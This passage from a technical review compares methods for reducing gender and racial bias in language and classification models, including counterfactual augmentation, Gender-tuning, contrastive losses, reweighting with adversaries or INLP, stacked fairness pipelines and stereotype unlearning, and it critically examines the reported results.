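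|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.531 | 1.447 | 1.415 | 117.8 |
| CDA | 0.208 | 0.703 | 1.037 | 118.0 |
| Loss term, λ = 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.000 | 1.252 | 120.3 |
| Loss term, λ = 1 | 0.218 | 0.000 | 1.049 | 121.0 |
| CDA and loss term, λ = 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.000 | 1.012 | 118.0 |

The combination of CDA and the loss term had the best score, or tied for it, on every bias measure that Qian and colleagues used. CDA did the most to even out the generated text, while the loss term removed the link between occupations and gendered words, which CDA only halved. The combination also had lower perplexity than the loss term alone.

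The combined model often beat the better single method by very little. On co-occurrence bias it scored 0.205 against 0.208 for CDA, a difference that could easily arise between two training runs. It was still biased on this measure, though less than its training text, which scored 0.340. Its zero for occupation bias is less impressive than it looks, because the loss term directly minimizes the quantity being measured.

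Both methods depend on a list of word pairs, so they mishandle gendered words with no counterpart, such as "pregnant". Qian and colleagues also wanted a future version of the loss to account for context, because the existing one penalizes a preference for "she" even when the text makes clear that the person is a woman.

### Masked-word prediction during fine-tuning

For transformers, Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Gender-tuning*, built the debiasing into fine-tuning itself, so that it needs no extra corpus. Gender-tuning hides the gendered words in each training example and has the model fill the gaps. "He is at 22 a powerful actor" might become "She is at 22 a powerful actress". The model then classifies the altered sentence, and the correct label is still that of the original. The training loss combines the two steps:

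L = α × L_mask + (1 − α) × L_task

L_mask is the loss on the hidden words, and L_task is the classification loss. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues found that α = 0.7 worked best. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks: judging whether film reviews are favourable, whether sentences are grammatical, and whether a passage answers a question.

They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. In one version, they trained the model to predict hidden words first and fine-tuned it afterwards. In another, they altered the sentences during fine-tuning but used only the classification loss. The figures below are average effect sizes on six SEAT tests of gender bias, where zero is neutral.

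| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Hidden words first, then fine-tuning | Altered sentences, classification loss only | Full Gender-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, reviews | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.395 | 0.176 |
| BERT, grammar | 0.181 | 0.551 | 0.406 | 0.096 |
| BERT, questions | 0.365 | 0.383 | 0.168 | 0.091 |
| RoBERTa, reviews | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.596 | 0.461 |
| RoBERTa, grammar | 0.210 | 0.273 | 0.518 | 0.166 |
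| RoBERTa, questions | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.331 | 0.230 |

The full method had the lowest bias score in every row, and its accuracy was never below that of ordinary fine-tuning. In seven of twelve cases, a version with a part missing was more biased than a model with no debiasing. This is stronger evidence for combining the parts than the small margins in the LSTM experiment, since here the parts often increased bias on their own.

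Why the combination works is less clear. The hidden-word loss is lowest when the model restores the original word, so training on it alone reinforces the associations already in the text. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues examined 300 altered sentences and found that only 17% had changed to the opposite gender. In 46% the model chose a neutral word such as "people", and in 29% it restored the same word. They argue that the combination works because each loss constrains the other: if the model restores a stereotyped word but then misclassifies the sentence, the total loss stays high and training continues.

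Results also varied between the tests included in these averages. For BERT on film reviews, the effect size fell from 1.15 to 0.31 on a test of how male and female names are associated with mathematics and art, but it rose on two of the other five tests. Because SEAT measures representations, these experiments do not show whether the classifiers treated men and women more equally in their decisions.

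### Contrastive losses

A contrastive loss pulls the representations of chosen pairs of sentences together and pushes others apart. It suits counterfactual data because a sentence and its gender-swapped copy are a natural pair to pull together. *MABEL* (2022) used this kind of loss on gender-swapped sentences from a data set on textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). It also included a masked-word loss to preserve the model's language ability.

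Published scores for MABEL conflict sharply. *TriCon-Fair* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a StereoSet gender score of 56.92 and a language-modelling score of 84.80 for BERT with MABEL. Parihar and colleagues list a gender score of 47.28 and a language-modelling score of 51.65, which is little better than random choice. Another contrastive method, FairFil, has a nearly neutral gender score of 50.93 in *TriCon-Fair*, but its language-modelling score of 44.85 is worse than chance.

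TriCon-Fair itself uses groups of three sentences. The first is the more stereotyping sentence of a CrowS-Pairs item, and the second is its counterpart about another group. The third is a new sentence, written by a language model, that reinforces the stereotype and changes some core element such as the person's profession. Training pulls the first two together and pushes the first and third apart:

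L_triplet = −log σ((s₊ − 0.5) / τ) − β log(1 − σ((s₋ − 0.2) / τ))

Here s₊ is the similarity between the first and second sentences, and s₋ is the similarity between the first and third. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, τ controls how sharply the loss responds, and β weights the second term. The loss is therefore small when s₊ is well above 0.5 and s₋ is well below 0.2. Other contrastive losses put both similarities into a single fraction, so a change in one alters the training signal for the other. Lyu and colleagues separated the two similarities to avoid this. They also added an ordinary language-modelling loss.

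On StereoSet, the method lowered BERT's gender score from 60.28 to 55.68 and GPT-2's from 62.65 to 55.43, while their language-modelling scores fell by 1.3 points or less. It had less effect on race, moving BERT's score only from 57.03 to 56.82. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 52.53 on gender, within the range that random choice would produce, and had a high language-modelling score of 92.48. Its race score was 45.47, so it was not neutral across attributes even on this one benchmark.

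Lyu and colleagues tested some of the parts separately on BERT. Without the language-modelling loss, the gender score was about the same (55.50), but the language-modelling score was four points lower. The loss therefore preserved the model's language ability but had no measurable effect on bias. Similarly, in an earlier experiment in *MABEL*, a version without the masked-word loss scored slightly better on an inference test of gender bias.

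Replacing the groups of three with pairs raised TriCon-Fair's gender score by 1.4 points to 57.12, a difference of about 15 of StereoSet's 1,026 gender items. The full model's language-modelling score is 84.17 in these tests but 82.89 in the main results, so small differences between versions should be treated with caution. The experiments do not include a model trained on the same counterfactual sentences with an ordinary loss. The CDA scores come from the earlier survey, whose models were trained on swapped Wikipedia text, so the comparison with CDA cannot separate the effect of the contrastive loss from that of the data.

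*Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning* (Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues, 2025) compared a contrastive method with CDA but did not combine them. The contrastive method's matching pairs were paraphrases, made by translating text into another language and back without changing the demographic group. The study measured the toxicity of Reddit post summaries and their faithfulness to the source, but not differences between groups. For Llama 2, CDA for gender cut toxicity from 0.083 to 0.021, while the contrastive method cut it only to 0.068. Faithfulness fell slightly under CDA, from 0.040 to 0.035, and rose to 0.325 under the contrastive method. Some of that gain may come from practice at summarizing, since the contrastive training used 18,000 posts with summaries.

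### Improving the counterfactuals

Context-CDA, by Parihar and colleagues, keeps the ordinary training loss and improves the gender-swapped sentences by rewriting and filtering them. To decide which rewritten sentences to discard, it samples several rephrasings of each, groups those that imply one another, and scores the sentence by how widely the probability is spread over the groups. A sentence whose rephrasings all mean the same thing gets a low score and stays in the training data.

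On CrowS-Pairs, BERT's gender score fell from 58.01 to 54.96 with plain CDA and to 53.43 with Context-CDA. GPT-2's score fell from 51.52 to 50.01 with plain CDA and to 50.76 with Context-CDA, so plain CDA came slightly closer to neutral. The benchmark has few gender pairs, so neither difference between the two methods means much. Parihar and colleagues tried filtering out 20%, 30% and 40% of sentences and judged 30% the best compromise. They did not test rewriting or filtering alone, so the contribution of each is unknown.

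A model that writes another model's training data can also pass on its biases. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) studied this for gender and cultural biases and found that the effects varied across ten tasks. A rewriter that adds context to "She is a doctor" may add stereotyped context, even if the pronoun was swapped beforehand.

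### Counterfactual prompts in reinforcement learning

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, provide the cleanest test of whether counterfactual data is enough without a change to the loss. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender (female or male) or race (Black or white). They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs where it should not.

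Their baseline used these pairs with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. GRPO compares answers only within a single prompt, so it doesn't require the two prompts in a pair to get similar answers. The baseline's answers became more helpful but also more biased, and it had the largest gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions of the five models trained. The bias grew partly because the reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person.

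Demir and colleagues then trained four more models, each with a different way of linking the two prompts:

- Response matching adds a penalty when the model's next-word probabilities differ between the prompts.
- Reward symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts, with the group words swapped, and averages the two scores.
- Reward expectation matching adds a penalty of ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average rewards for answers to the two prompts.
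- Transformed reward expectation matching makes a similar comparison, but scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. If the reward model favours one prompt as such, the effect cancels out.

All four methods slowed the growth of bias with little loss of helpfulness, but none prevented it. The starting model, trained only on conversations that mention no people, was still less biased than any of the later models, but it was also much less helpful.

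Response matching did well on tests with fixed answer choices but much worse on free-form answers. Its answers to the two prompts began alike and then diverged, with short remarks about the person's race or gender inserted. Three language-model judges gave the transformed method the highest scores for consistency between groups. The transformed method's remaining faults were mostly unrequested comments or disclaimers about the person's group, and less often differences in the advice itself.

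## Balanced training data combined with adversarial training or projection

*Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) measured bias in a model's decisions, whereas most experiments with gender-swapped text measured it in representations or word probabilities. The paper combined balanced training with adversarial training, and also with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly removes the directions a linear classifier could use to predict the protected attribute. Balanced training reweights or drops examples without changing their wording. It needs no list of gendered or racial words, but it needs a group label for every training example.

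### Tweets, biographies and a frozen encoder

The first data set, MOJI, has 100,000 English tweets for training and 8,000 each for tuning and testing. The task is to tell happy tweets from sad ones, as indicated by an emoji that is hidden from the model. The protected attribute is race, inferred from whether a tweet resembles African American English or Standard American English. The training data are skewed on purpose:

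| | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 40% | 10% |
| Standard American English | 10% | 40% |

Each dialect and each mood makes up half of the data, but a model could correctly predict the mood of 80% of the training tweets from the dialect alone.

The second data set, BIOS, has about 396,000 online biographies, each labelled with one of 28 occupations and the person's gender (male or female). Here the skew comes from the occupations themselves. In the version used in *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024), women make up 91% of nurses and 15% of surgeons.

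For both data sets, Han and colleagues report accuracy and a single gap figure. This figure is the root mean square of the equal-opportunity gaps for each possible answer, so large gaps count for more. An occupation that a model never predicts adds nothing to the figure, because its true positive rate is zero for every group. Eshuijs and colleagues saw this happen with two rare occupations in classifiers they trained by reinforcement learning.

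Han and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a small network on its output, so this was not fine-tuning in the full sense. The encoder was BERT for the biographies and DeepMoji, an older network trained to predict emojis, for the tweets. Debiasing could change how the small network used information about race or gender, but not what the encoder supplied.

### Weights that balance the groups within each label

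Let n be the number of training examples, n(y) the number with label y, and n(y,g) the number with label y from group g. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, which can be split by label and group:

L = Σ_y Σ_g [n(y,g) / n] × L(y,g)

L(y,g) is the average loss on examples with that label from that group. The more examples a group has, the more its loss matters. To give all groups the same influence within a label, Han and colleagues replace n(y,g) with an equal share of the label's examples, n(y)/|G|, where |G| is the number of groups:

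L_EO = Σ_y Σ_g [n(y) / (|G| × n)] × L(y,g)

Dividing the second coefficient by the first gives the weight for each example:

w(y,g) = n(y) / (|G| × n(y,g))

Happy tweets make up 50% of MOJI. Happy tweets in African American English are 40% of the data and get a weight of 50 / (2 × 40) = 0.625, while those in Standard American English are 10% and get a weight of 50 / (2 × 10) = 2.5. Each group then counts as 25% of the data. For sad tweets, the two weights are swapped.

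The loss is related to equal opportunity through each group's true positive rate. L(y,g) is the average of −log p over examples with label y in group g, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Lowering L(y,g) tends to raise the share of those examples that the model gets right, which is the group's true positive rate for that label. The weights keep a large group from dominating a small one, but nothing in the loss requires their true positive rates to be equal. On MOJI, the weights cut the gap in true positive rates from 31.0 to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%.

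Down-sampling serves the same goal by discarding examples from the larger group. Han and colleagues tried both techniques on BIOS with three balancing rules. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the gap.

| What is balanced | Reweighting | Down-sampling | Biographies left after down-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3 / 16.0 | 82.3 / 16.0 | 257,000 |
| Men and women overall | 82.3 / 15.6 | 82.1 / 15.9 | 237,000 |
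| Men and women within each occupation | 75.7 / 13.9 | 79.4 / 9.7 | 37,000 |
| Every combination of gender and occupation | 74.7 / 7.4 | 66.1 / 10.9 | 5,000 |

Balancing men and women overall has almost no effect, because their totals are already similar and the skew lies within occupations. The third rule is the equal-opportunity rule derived above. The fourth, joint balance, also gives every occupation the same influence, so rare occupations are weighted far above their share of the data and accuracy falls.

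Down-sampling within occupations left only 37,000 of 257,000 biographies. Balancing men and women in each occupation would have left more, but the figure fits a procedure that also preserves each occupation's share of the data. Under such a procedure, one badly skewed occupation can determine how much data is lost overall. Only about 7% of dietitians are men, so balancing that occupation means keeping about 14.5% of its biographies. Keeping the same fraction of every other occupation leaves about 37,000 in total.

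### Adding adversaries or INLP

With balancing weights added, the objective of adversarial training is

min_M max_A Σ_i [w_i × ℓ(y_i, ŷ_i) − λ × ℓ(g_i, ĝ_i)]

M is the main network, A is the adversary, ℓ is the prediction loss, ŷ_i is M's prediction of the label for example i, and ĝ_i is A's prediction of the group. Training adjusts A to maximize the expression by predicting the group well, and adjusts M to minimize it by predicting the label well while making the group hard for A to predict. The constant λ sets how strongly M is penalized for revealing the group, and the weights w_i apply only to the main task. Han and colleagues used three adversaries in their combinations, with a further penalty to make them rely on different features. To combine INLP with balanced training, they first trained the balanced classifier and then projected its learned representations.

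The results below are averages over five runs. DTO, the distance to the optimum, combines accuracy and the gap into one number, and lower is better.

| Method | MOJI accuracy | MOJI gap | MOJI DTO | BIOS accuracy | BIOS gap | BIOS DTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.6 | 31.0 | 0.261 | 82.3 | 16.0 | 0.110 |
| Down-sampling | 71.9 | 23.2 | 0.178 | 79.4 | 9.7 | 0.057 |
| Reweighting | 74.0 | 21.5 | 0.155 | 74.7 | 7.4 | 0.095 |
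| Adversaries | 74.5 | 18.5 | 0.123 | 81.1 | 12.6 | 0.076 |
| INLP | 68.5 | 33.8 | 0.300 | 70.5 | 6.7 | 0.145 |
| Adversaries + down-sampling | 72.2 | 14.3 | 0.085 | 79.3 | 9.9 | 0.059 |
| Adversaries + reweighting | 74.6 | 18.9 | 0.127 | 74.1 | 7.2 | 0.102 |
| INLP + down-sampling | 72.1 | 18.4 | 0.127 | 73.2 | 5.9 | 0.112 |
| INLP + reweighting | 72.3 | 15.7 | 0.099 | 73.6 | 5.6 | 0.107 |

INLP with reweighting produced the smallest gap on BIOS, cutting it from 16.0 to 5.6 points, but it lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 73.6%. Part of the lost accuracy probably comes from balancing occupations as well as genders, because the reweighting row for BIOS matches the earlier table's result for joint balance, not the one for equal-opportunity weights. On MOJI the two weighting rules are equivalent because happy and sad tweets are already equally common.

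### Testing the combinations with distance to the optimum

To calculate DTO, Han and colleagues turn the gap into a fairness score of 100 minus the gap. They divide each method's accuracy and fairness by the best values that any method in the comparison achieved, then measure the straight-line distance to the point (1, 1):

DTO = √[(1 − accuracy / best accuracy)² + (1 − fairness / best fairness)²]

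On BIOS the best accuracy was 82.4%, from a model described below, and the best fairness was 94.4, from INLP with reweighting. That pair therefore loses nothing on fairness. Its accuracy ratio is 73.6 / 82.4 = 0.893, which gives a DTO of 0.107. For down-sampling alone, the ratios are 79.4 / 82.4 = 0.964 and 90.3 / 94.4 = 0.957, so

DTO = √(0.036² + 0.043²) ≈ 0.057

Down-sampling alone therefore comes much closer to the optimum than the pair with the smallest gap, which scores about the same as no debiasing (0.110).

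Han and colleagues conclude that the combined methods "appreciably outperform" their parts and that balancing and removing group information are complementary. Their DTO figures show this improvement for three of the four combinations on MOJI. The fourth, adversaries with reweighting, practically tied with adversaries alone (0.127 against 0.123). On BIOS, every combination did worse than at least one of its parts.

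The claim is better supported if only the gap is considered. On BIOS, three of the four combinations had a smaller gap than either part, although adversaries with reweighting improved on reweighting by only 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. The two INLP combinations were also more accurate than INLP alone. Whether a combination is better therefore depends on how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth. DTO treats equal proportional losses of accuracy and fairness as equally bad. INLP with reweighting would beat down-sampling on BIOS only if a loss of fairness counted about 2.3 times as much as a loss of accuracy.

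The benefit of combining methods is clearest for INLP on MOJI. Alone, INLP made the gap slightly larger and the classifier less accurate, but after reweighting it lowered the gap from 21.5 to 15.7 points. This is probably because dialect and mood are entangled in the skewed data, so removing one damages the other, and balanced training partly separates them first. These results varied by three or four points between runs.

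A model's DTO can also change from table to table, because the best results in each comparison set the scale. Down-sampling on BIOS, for example, gets 0.043 when Han and colleagues compare it only with other balancing methods. *Fair Enough* (2023) points out that DTO assesses a single chosen model. Most debiasing methods have a setting, such as λ, that trades accuracy for fairness, and the result at one setting may give a poor idea of the results at others.

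### A network that receives the group as input

Adversaries and projection hide the group from the classifier. The gated model, also by Han and colleagues, does the opposite. It passes each text representation x through a shared network E and through a second network E_g reserved for the person's group, then gives both outputs to the classifier C:

ŷ = C(E(x), E_g(x))

They argue that groups use language differently, so a classifier that ignores group membership may work poorly for one of them even after balanced training. The drawback of using group membership is that someone has to supply it whenever the model makes a decision.

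On its own, the gated model was the most biased in the study. Its gap on MOJI was 65.2 points, more than double the ordinary classifier's 31.0, and its accuracy fell to 64.8%. A model that labelled every African American English tweet happy and every other tweet sad would have a gap of 100, so this one relied heavily on dialect to predict mood. On BIOS it had the best accuracy, 82.4%, but a gap of 19.2 points.

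Reweighting the data removes the reward for that shortcut. With reweighting, the gated model's gap on MOJI fell to 13.8 points and its accuracy rose to 74.9%. Both results are better than those of reweighting alone (21.5 points and 74.0%) or any combination with adversaries or INLP. Extra capacity does not explain the gain, because an ordinary reweighted classifier with more parameters (2.9 million, against the gated model's 2.3 million) still had a gap of 20.9 points. On BIOS, gating reduced the gap only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.1 points under reweighting and from 9.7 to 9.2 under down-sampling.

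Han and colleagues also trained the gated model without balancing the data and adjusted it afterward. They mixed the outputs of the two group networks, rather than sending each text only through its own group's network, and chose the proportions that gave the smallest gap on the tuning data while keeping accuracy above a threshold. On MOJI, this gave a gap of 7.1 points, 73.5% accuracy, and the best DTO in the study (0.019). The chosen proportions put most of the weight on the other group's network, in one case 99%. Making the same adjustment to a gated model trained on balanced data brought no further benefit.

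Shifting the training data past an equal balance is simpler and also rivalled the combined methods. Han and colleagues made African American English tweets 40% of the happy training examples and 60% of the sad ones, instead of 50% of each. Reweighting to that target gave a gap of 11.3 points and 74.5% accuracy on MOJI, against 14.3 points and 72.2% for adversaries with down-sampling. They chose the 40% target using the test results, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. The same target amplified the bias when applied to the gated model.

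### How well the single methods do when retuned

A combination can look better than its parts because the parts were badly tuned. Han and colleagues acknowledge that INLP and the adversaries do better with more extensive tuning. The toolkit fairlib supports such tuning, and its creators used it to rerun the single methods on both data sets. Eshuijs and colleagues later reran several of them with their own code. Both groups tested classifiers built on the same kinds of encoder. Each cell gives accuracy, then the gap.

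| Method | MOJI, 2022 rerun | MOJI, 2024 rerun | BIOS, 2022 rerun | BIOS, 2024 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.3 / 38.8 | 72.3 / 38.1 | 82.3 / 14.9 | 81.0 / 16.4 |
| Down-sampling | 75.4 / 12.3 | 75.4 / 10.4 | 83.8 / 9.5 | 79.2 / 8.4 |
| Equal-opportunity weights | not reported | 75.5 / 11.4 | not reported | 80.1 / 7.1 |
| One adversary | 75.6 / 10.7 | not reported | 81.7 / 9.3 | not reported |
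| Several adversaries | 75.6 / 9.6 | 75.6 / 11.6 | 81.9 / 9.4 | 80.8 / 8.5 |
| INLP | 73.3 / 14.4 | 63.5 / 24.1 | 82.3 / 11.4 | 80.2 / 9.7 |

On MOJI, every retuned single method except INLP had a smaller gap and higher accuracy than all four of Han and colleagues' combinations with adversaries or INLP. The apparent gains from combining methods on MOJI may therefore reflect poor tuning of the individual methods. Fairlib can run combinations, but its creators published no results for them, so it is unknown whether retuned combinations would beat retuned single methods.

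In the 2022 rerun on BIOS, down-sampling raised accuracy by 1.6 points and reduced the gap, and no other method clearly improved both. In the 2024 rerun, down-sampling lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Results from the equal-opportunity weights varied even more between studies. Han and colleagues had got 75.7% accuracy and a gap of 13.9 points from weights that are the same in theory, so implementation alone can matter more than the choice of method.

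Eshuijs and colleagues also tested one combination on BIOS, applying a single projection before training with equal-opportunity weights. The projection removes the average difference between men's and women's representations within each occupation. The gap was 13.9 points with the projection alone, 7.1 with the weights alone and 7.4 with both. The difference between the last two is within the normal variation between runs. Giving the weighted classifier each person's gender as an input had just as little effect, with a gap of 7.2. With the weights in place, the amount of gender information in the representations hardly affected the gap.

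They also tried joint-balance weights without projection, which gave a gap of 6.1 points and 72.1% accuracy. These results are close to the 5.6 points and 73.6% that Han and colleagues obtained with INLP and reweighting, which suggests that the weights accounted for most of the fairness gain and accuracy loss in their best pair of methods.

### Fine-tuning the encoder as well

Yin, Wang and Ling (*MABR*, 2025) fine-tuned BERT itself on tweets and biographies from the same sources. Their adversarial training needs no group labels, which they use only to measure the result. They attach a small classifier to each layer and train it to predict, from that layer's output, whether BERT will answer correctly. The classifier is never given the task, so a confident prediction of success suggests that BERT is relying on a superficial cue. They flag examples with such predictions, along with those BERT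 gets wrong, and train an adversary at every layer to distinguish flagged examples from the rest. The loss penalizes BERT when the adversaries succeed.

On tweets, the procedure reduced the gap from 24.3 points under ordinary fine-tuning to 13.7, while accuracy fell from 77.1% to 76.6%. On biographies, the gap fell from 13.5 to 10.1 points and accuracy from 86.9% to 85.7%. INLP left larger gaps, 19.8 points on tweets and 13.1 on biographies, even though it had access to the group labels. The procedure does not ensure that the cues it suppresses concern race or gender, so the reduction depends on how strongly the model's shortcuts correlate with group membership.

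In one test, Yin and colleagues found suspicious examples in the same way but gave them extra weight in training instead of using adversaries. The gaps were 16.8 points on tweets and 13.1 points on biographies, both larger than with adversaries. This weighting differs from balanced training because it ignores the groups, and they did not test it in combination with adversaries.

Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, compared three other ways to debias during fine-tuning. Their model was a transformer for images, not language, which they fine-tuned on photographs of faces with gender as the protected attribute. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

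W = W₀ + BAᵀ

B and A are thin matrices, here with four columns each. For a 768 by 768 matrix, that means training 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. The correction, called an adapter, is a separate object that people can share. A company could train one adapter for its task while a compliance officer trained another on gender labels that the company never sees.

They tested three uses of the gender adapter:

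- Unlearning trains an adapter to recognize gender, subtracts it from the model and then fine-tunes on the task. It removes an ability instead of lowering the probability of chosen outputs, as unlearning usually does in language models.
- Adversarial training alternates between the two adapters, training the gender adapter to make gender harder to predict and the task adapter to do the task.
- The orthogonality loss trains the task adapter with a penalty intended to keep it from overlapping with the gender adapter. The published formula penalizes distance from the identity matrix, although orthogonal adapters would have a product of zero, so it may contain a misprint.

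The figures below are gaps in true positive rates between men and women, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Unlearning | Adversarial training | Orthogonality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Bald | 43.3 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Smiling | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Wearing a hat | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

On this measure, the orthogonality loss reduced bias in two of the four tasks, although Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude that it does so consistently. Most of the evidence comes from the baldness task. There, the model with ordinary fine-tuning labelled women bald less than 1% as often as men, and its gap of 43.3 points varied by 18 points between runs, so the true positive rate for women was probably calculated from few photographs.

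Adversarial training reduced the gap in all four tasks but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 points. For baldness, the share of people labelled bald who really were bald dropped from 57.5% to 30.4%. The orthogonality loss slightly raised accuracy in every task. Neither method improved demographic parity much. The difference in how often the model labelled men and women as over 40 was 20.4 points after ordinary fine-tuning, 18.1 with adversarial training and 20.7 with the orthogonality loss. Kamalaruban and colleagues left combinations of the losses, such as adversarial training with the orthogonality loss, to future work.

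## Stacked interventions on income and credit predictions

The experiments on tweets and biographies covered only a few pairs of methods. *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) tested 50 combinations of two or three methods, though on tabular data about people and with a much simpler model than a transformer. A combination could change the data, the training and the final decisions of the same classifier.

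### Sixty pipelines for logistic regression

Of their nine methods, two change the training data, four change the training and three change the finished decisions. A pipeline could use one method from a stage or skip the stage, which gives 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 possibilities: 24 with three methods, 26 with two, nine with one and a baseline with none. The classifier was always a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and turns the total into a probability. Ghai and colleagues used three random splits of each of four data sets:

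| Data set | People | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (1994 US census) | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Age |
| COMPAS (Florida defendants) | 6,167 | Reoffending within two years | Race |
| Bank Marketing (Portugal) | 30,488 | Buying a term deposit | Age |

They call men, white defendants and people over 25 the privileged groups.

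Adding debiasing methods narrowed the gaps between groups on average but rarely eliminated them. Across the seven group fairness measures, the share of gaps below 0.01, or one percentage point, rose from 2% with no debiasing to 12% with three methods.

Adding a third debiasing method did little to improve fairness. Ghai and colleagues averaged each fairness measure over all pipelines with the same number of methods, then compared the averages on each data set. Two methods beat one in 56% of these comparisons, but three beat two in only half. On accuracy and F1 (a score lowered by both missed positives and false alarms), three methods did worse than two in 75% of comparisons, or six of the eight from two measures on four data sets.

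F1 fell more for the groups the methods were supposed to help. With three debiasing methods instead of none, it dropped from 69% to 61% for privileged groups and from 63% to 49% for unprivileged groups, doubling the gap from 6 to 12 points. The share of unprivileged people who received a favourable prediction rose from 34% to 44%, but many of the extra predictions were wrong, since false positives became more common in these groups.

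Combining two methods improved demographic parity most, narrowing the gap between groups from 12 to 5 points. Pipelines with three methods raised the overall rate of favourable predictions by 7 points. A lender might accept this increase, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs could not.

Some gaps also narrowed because error rates rose. On the census data, Ghai and colleagues examined 13 pipelines that narrowed the gap between men and women in false negative rates, here the share of high earners whom the classifier labels as low earners. In ten of them, the rate rose for men, women or both. The other three lowered it for both groups.

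Ghai and colleagues are more optimistic about the trade-off between fairness and F1. The rank correlation between F1 and the demographic parity gap was 0.678 with no debiasing, so higher F1 went with more bias, and −0.056 with three methods combined. They take the decline as a sign that stacking makes it easier to achieve both fairness and high F1. But the 0.678 figure is based on only 12 results, three from each data set, and may mostly reflect differences between the data sets. A correlation near zero also does not mean that F1 is high.

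### How one substitution changed the ranking

Which methods a pipeline contained mattered more than how many. The pipeline that appeared most often in the top ten across the measures consisted of three parts:

- Optimized preprocessing edits the training data to weaken its link to the protected attribute, while limiting how far each record changes.
- The GerryFair classifier learns in competition with an auditor that searches for unfair treatment.
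- Reject option classification changes only the decisions the classifier is unsure about, in favour of the unprivileged group and against the privileged one.

Ghai and colleagues then replaced the last part of the pipeline with equalized-odds post-processing, which randomly changes decisions, with probabilities chosen to equalize the groups' error rates. The new pipeline appeared in the bottom ten more often than any other.

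However, this "worst" pipeline had the smallest demographic parity gap of all 60 and the smallest gap in false negative rates, which is the same size as the equal-opportunity gap. It did poorly on other measures, ranking 56th on accuracy, 52nd on F1 and last on consistency, which checks whether people with similar records get the same prediction. Random changes to decisions probably lowered its consistency, because nine of the ten least consistent pipelines made such changes. Judged only on equal opportunity, the substitution would have been an improvement, from sixth place to first.

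Another weakness of the rankings is that the averages for pipelines with optimized preprocessing may cover fewer data sets than the rest, because Ghai and colleagues had trouble running that method on the Bank Marketing data.

They also note that combinations dominate the top ten for every fairness measure. Since 50 of the 60 pipelines are combinations, chance would give them about 83% of the places. They hold 69 of the 80 places, or 86%, across the eight fairness measures in the published rankings. Combinations have an advantage on only some measures. They take all 30 top-ten places for demographic parity, false positive rates and false negative rates, but the best pipeline uses no debiasing when the measure is how often a favourable prediction turns out to be wrong in each group.

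Some of this should carry over to transformers. Methods that change finished decisions need only a classifier's outputs, and a pipeline can improve one measure while worsening another whatever the model. But logistic regression has no pre-training or learned representations, so the study cannot test projection, unlearning or any other upstream method. Methods for simple classifiers also do not always fit transformers. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) concerns transformers that are pre-trained on many tables and then label new records from a few examples without further training. Standard fairness training does not readily apply to them because there is no task-specific training to modify.

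### Unlearning with a penalty for reversal

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, stacked methods on language models themselves. They tested unlearning upstream, CDA downstream and the two together on three chat models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Phi-3 Mini with 3.8 billion and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. The unlearning step uses questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Let p_s be the model's probability for the stereotyped answer and p_a its probability for the other one. The loss has four terms:

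L = −λ₁L_unlearn + λ₂L_learn + λ₃L_gap + λ₄L_norm

- L_unlearn = −log p_s. The minus sign in front of λ₁ makes training increase this term, which lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer.
- L_learn = −log p_a. Training decreases this term, which raises the probability of the other answer.
- L_gap = (p_s − p_a)². This is zero when the two answers are equally likely and grows when either one pulls ahead.
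- L_norm measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of its original version on neutral prompts. It protects general language ability.

The λs are weights. Without the gap term, the first two terms would drive p_s to 0 and p_a to 1, a complete reversal in which the model always answers "men" where it used to favour "women". The gap term counters this by pushing the two probabilities back together as soon as p_a exceeds p_s.

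Arzaghi and colleagues trained models with some terms left out to see what each term contributed. The table gives the remaining difference between the two answers' probabilities, after scaling each pair to add up to 1. Daggers mark models that ended up favouring the anti-stereotyped answer.

| Terms in the loss | Llama | Gemma | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning step | 0.560 | 0.614 | 0.418 |
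| L_unlearn only | 0.264 | 0.074 | 0.272 |
| L_learn only | 0.236 | 0.074 | 0.122† |
| L_gap only | 0.224 | 0.128† | 0.064† |
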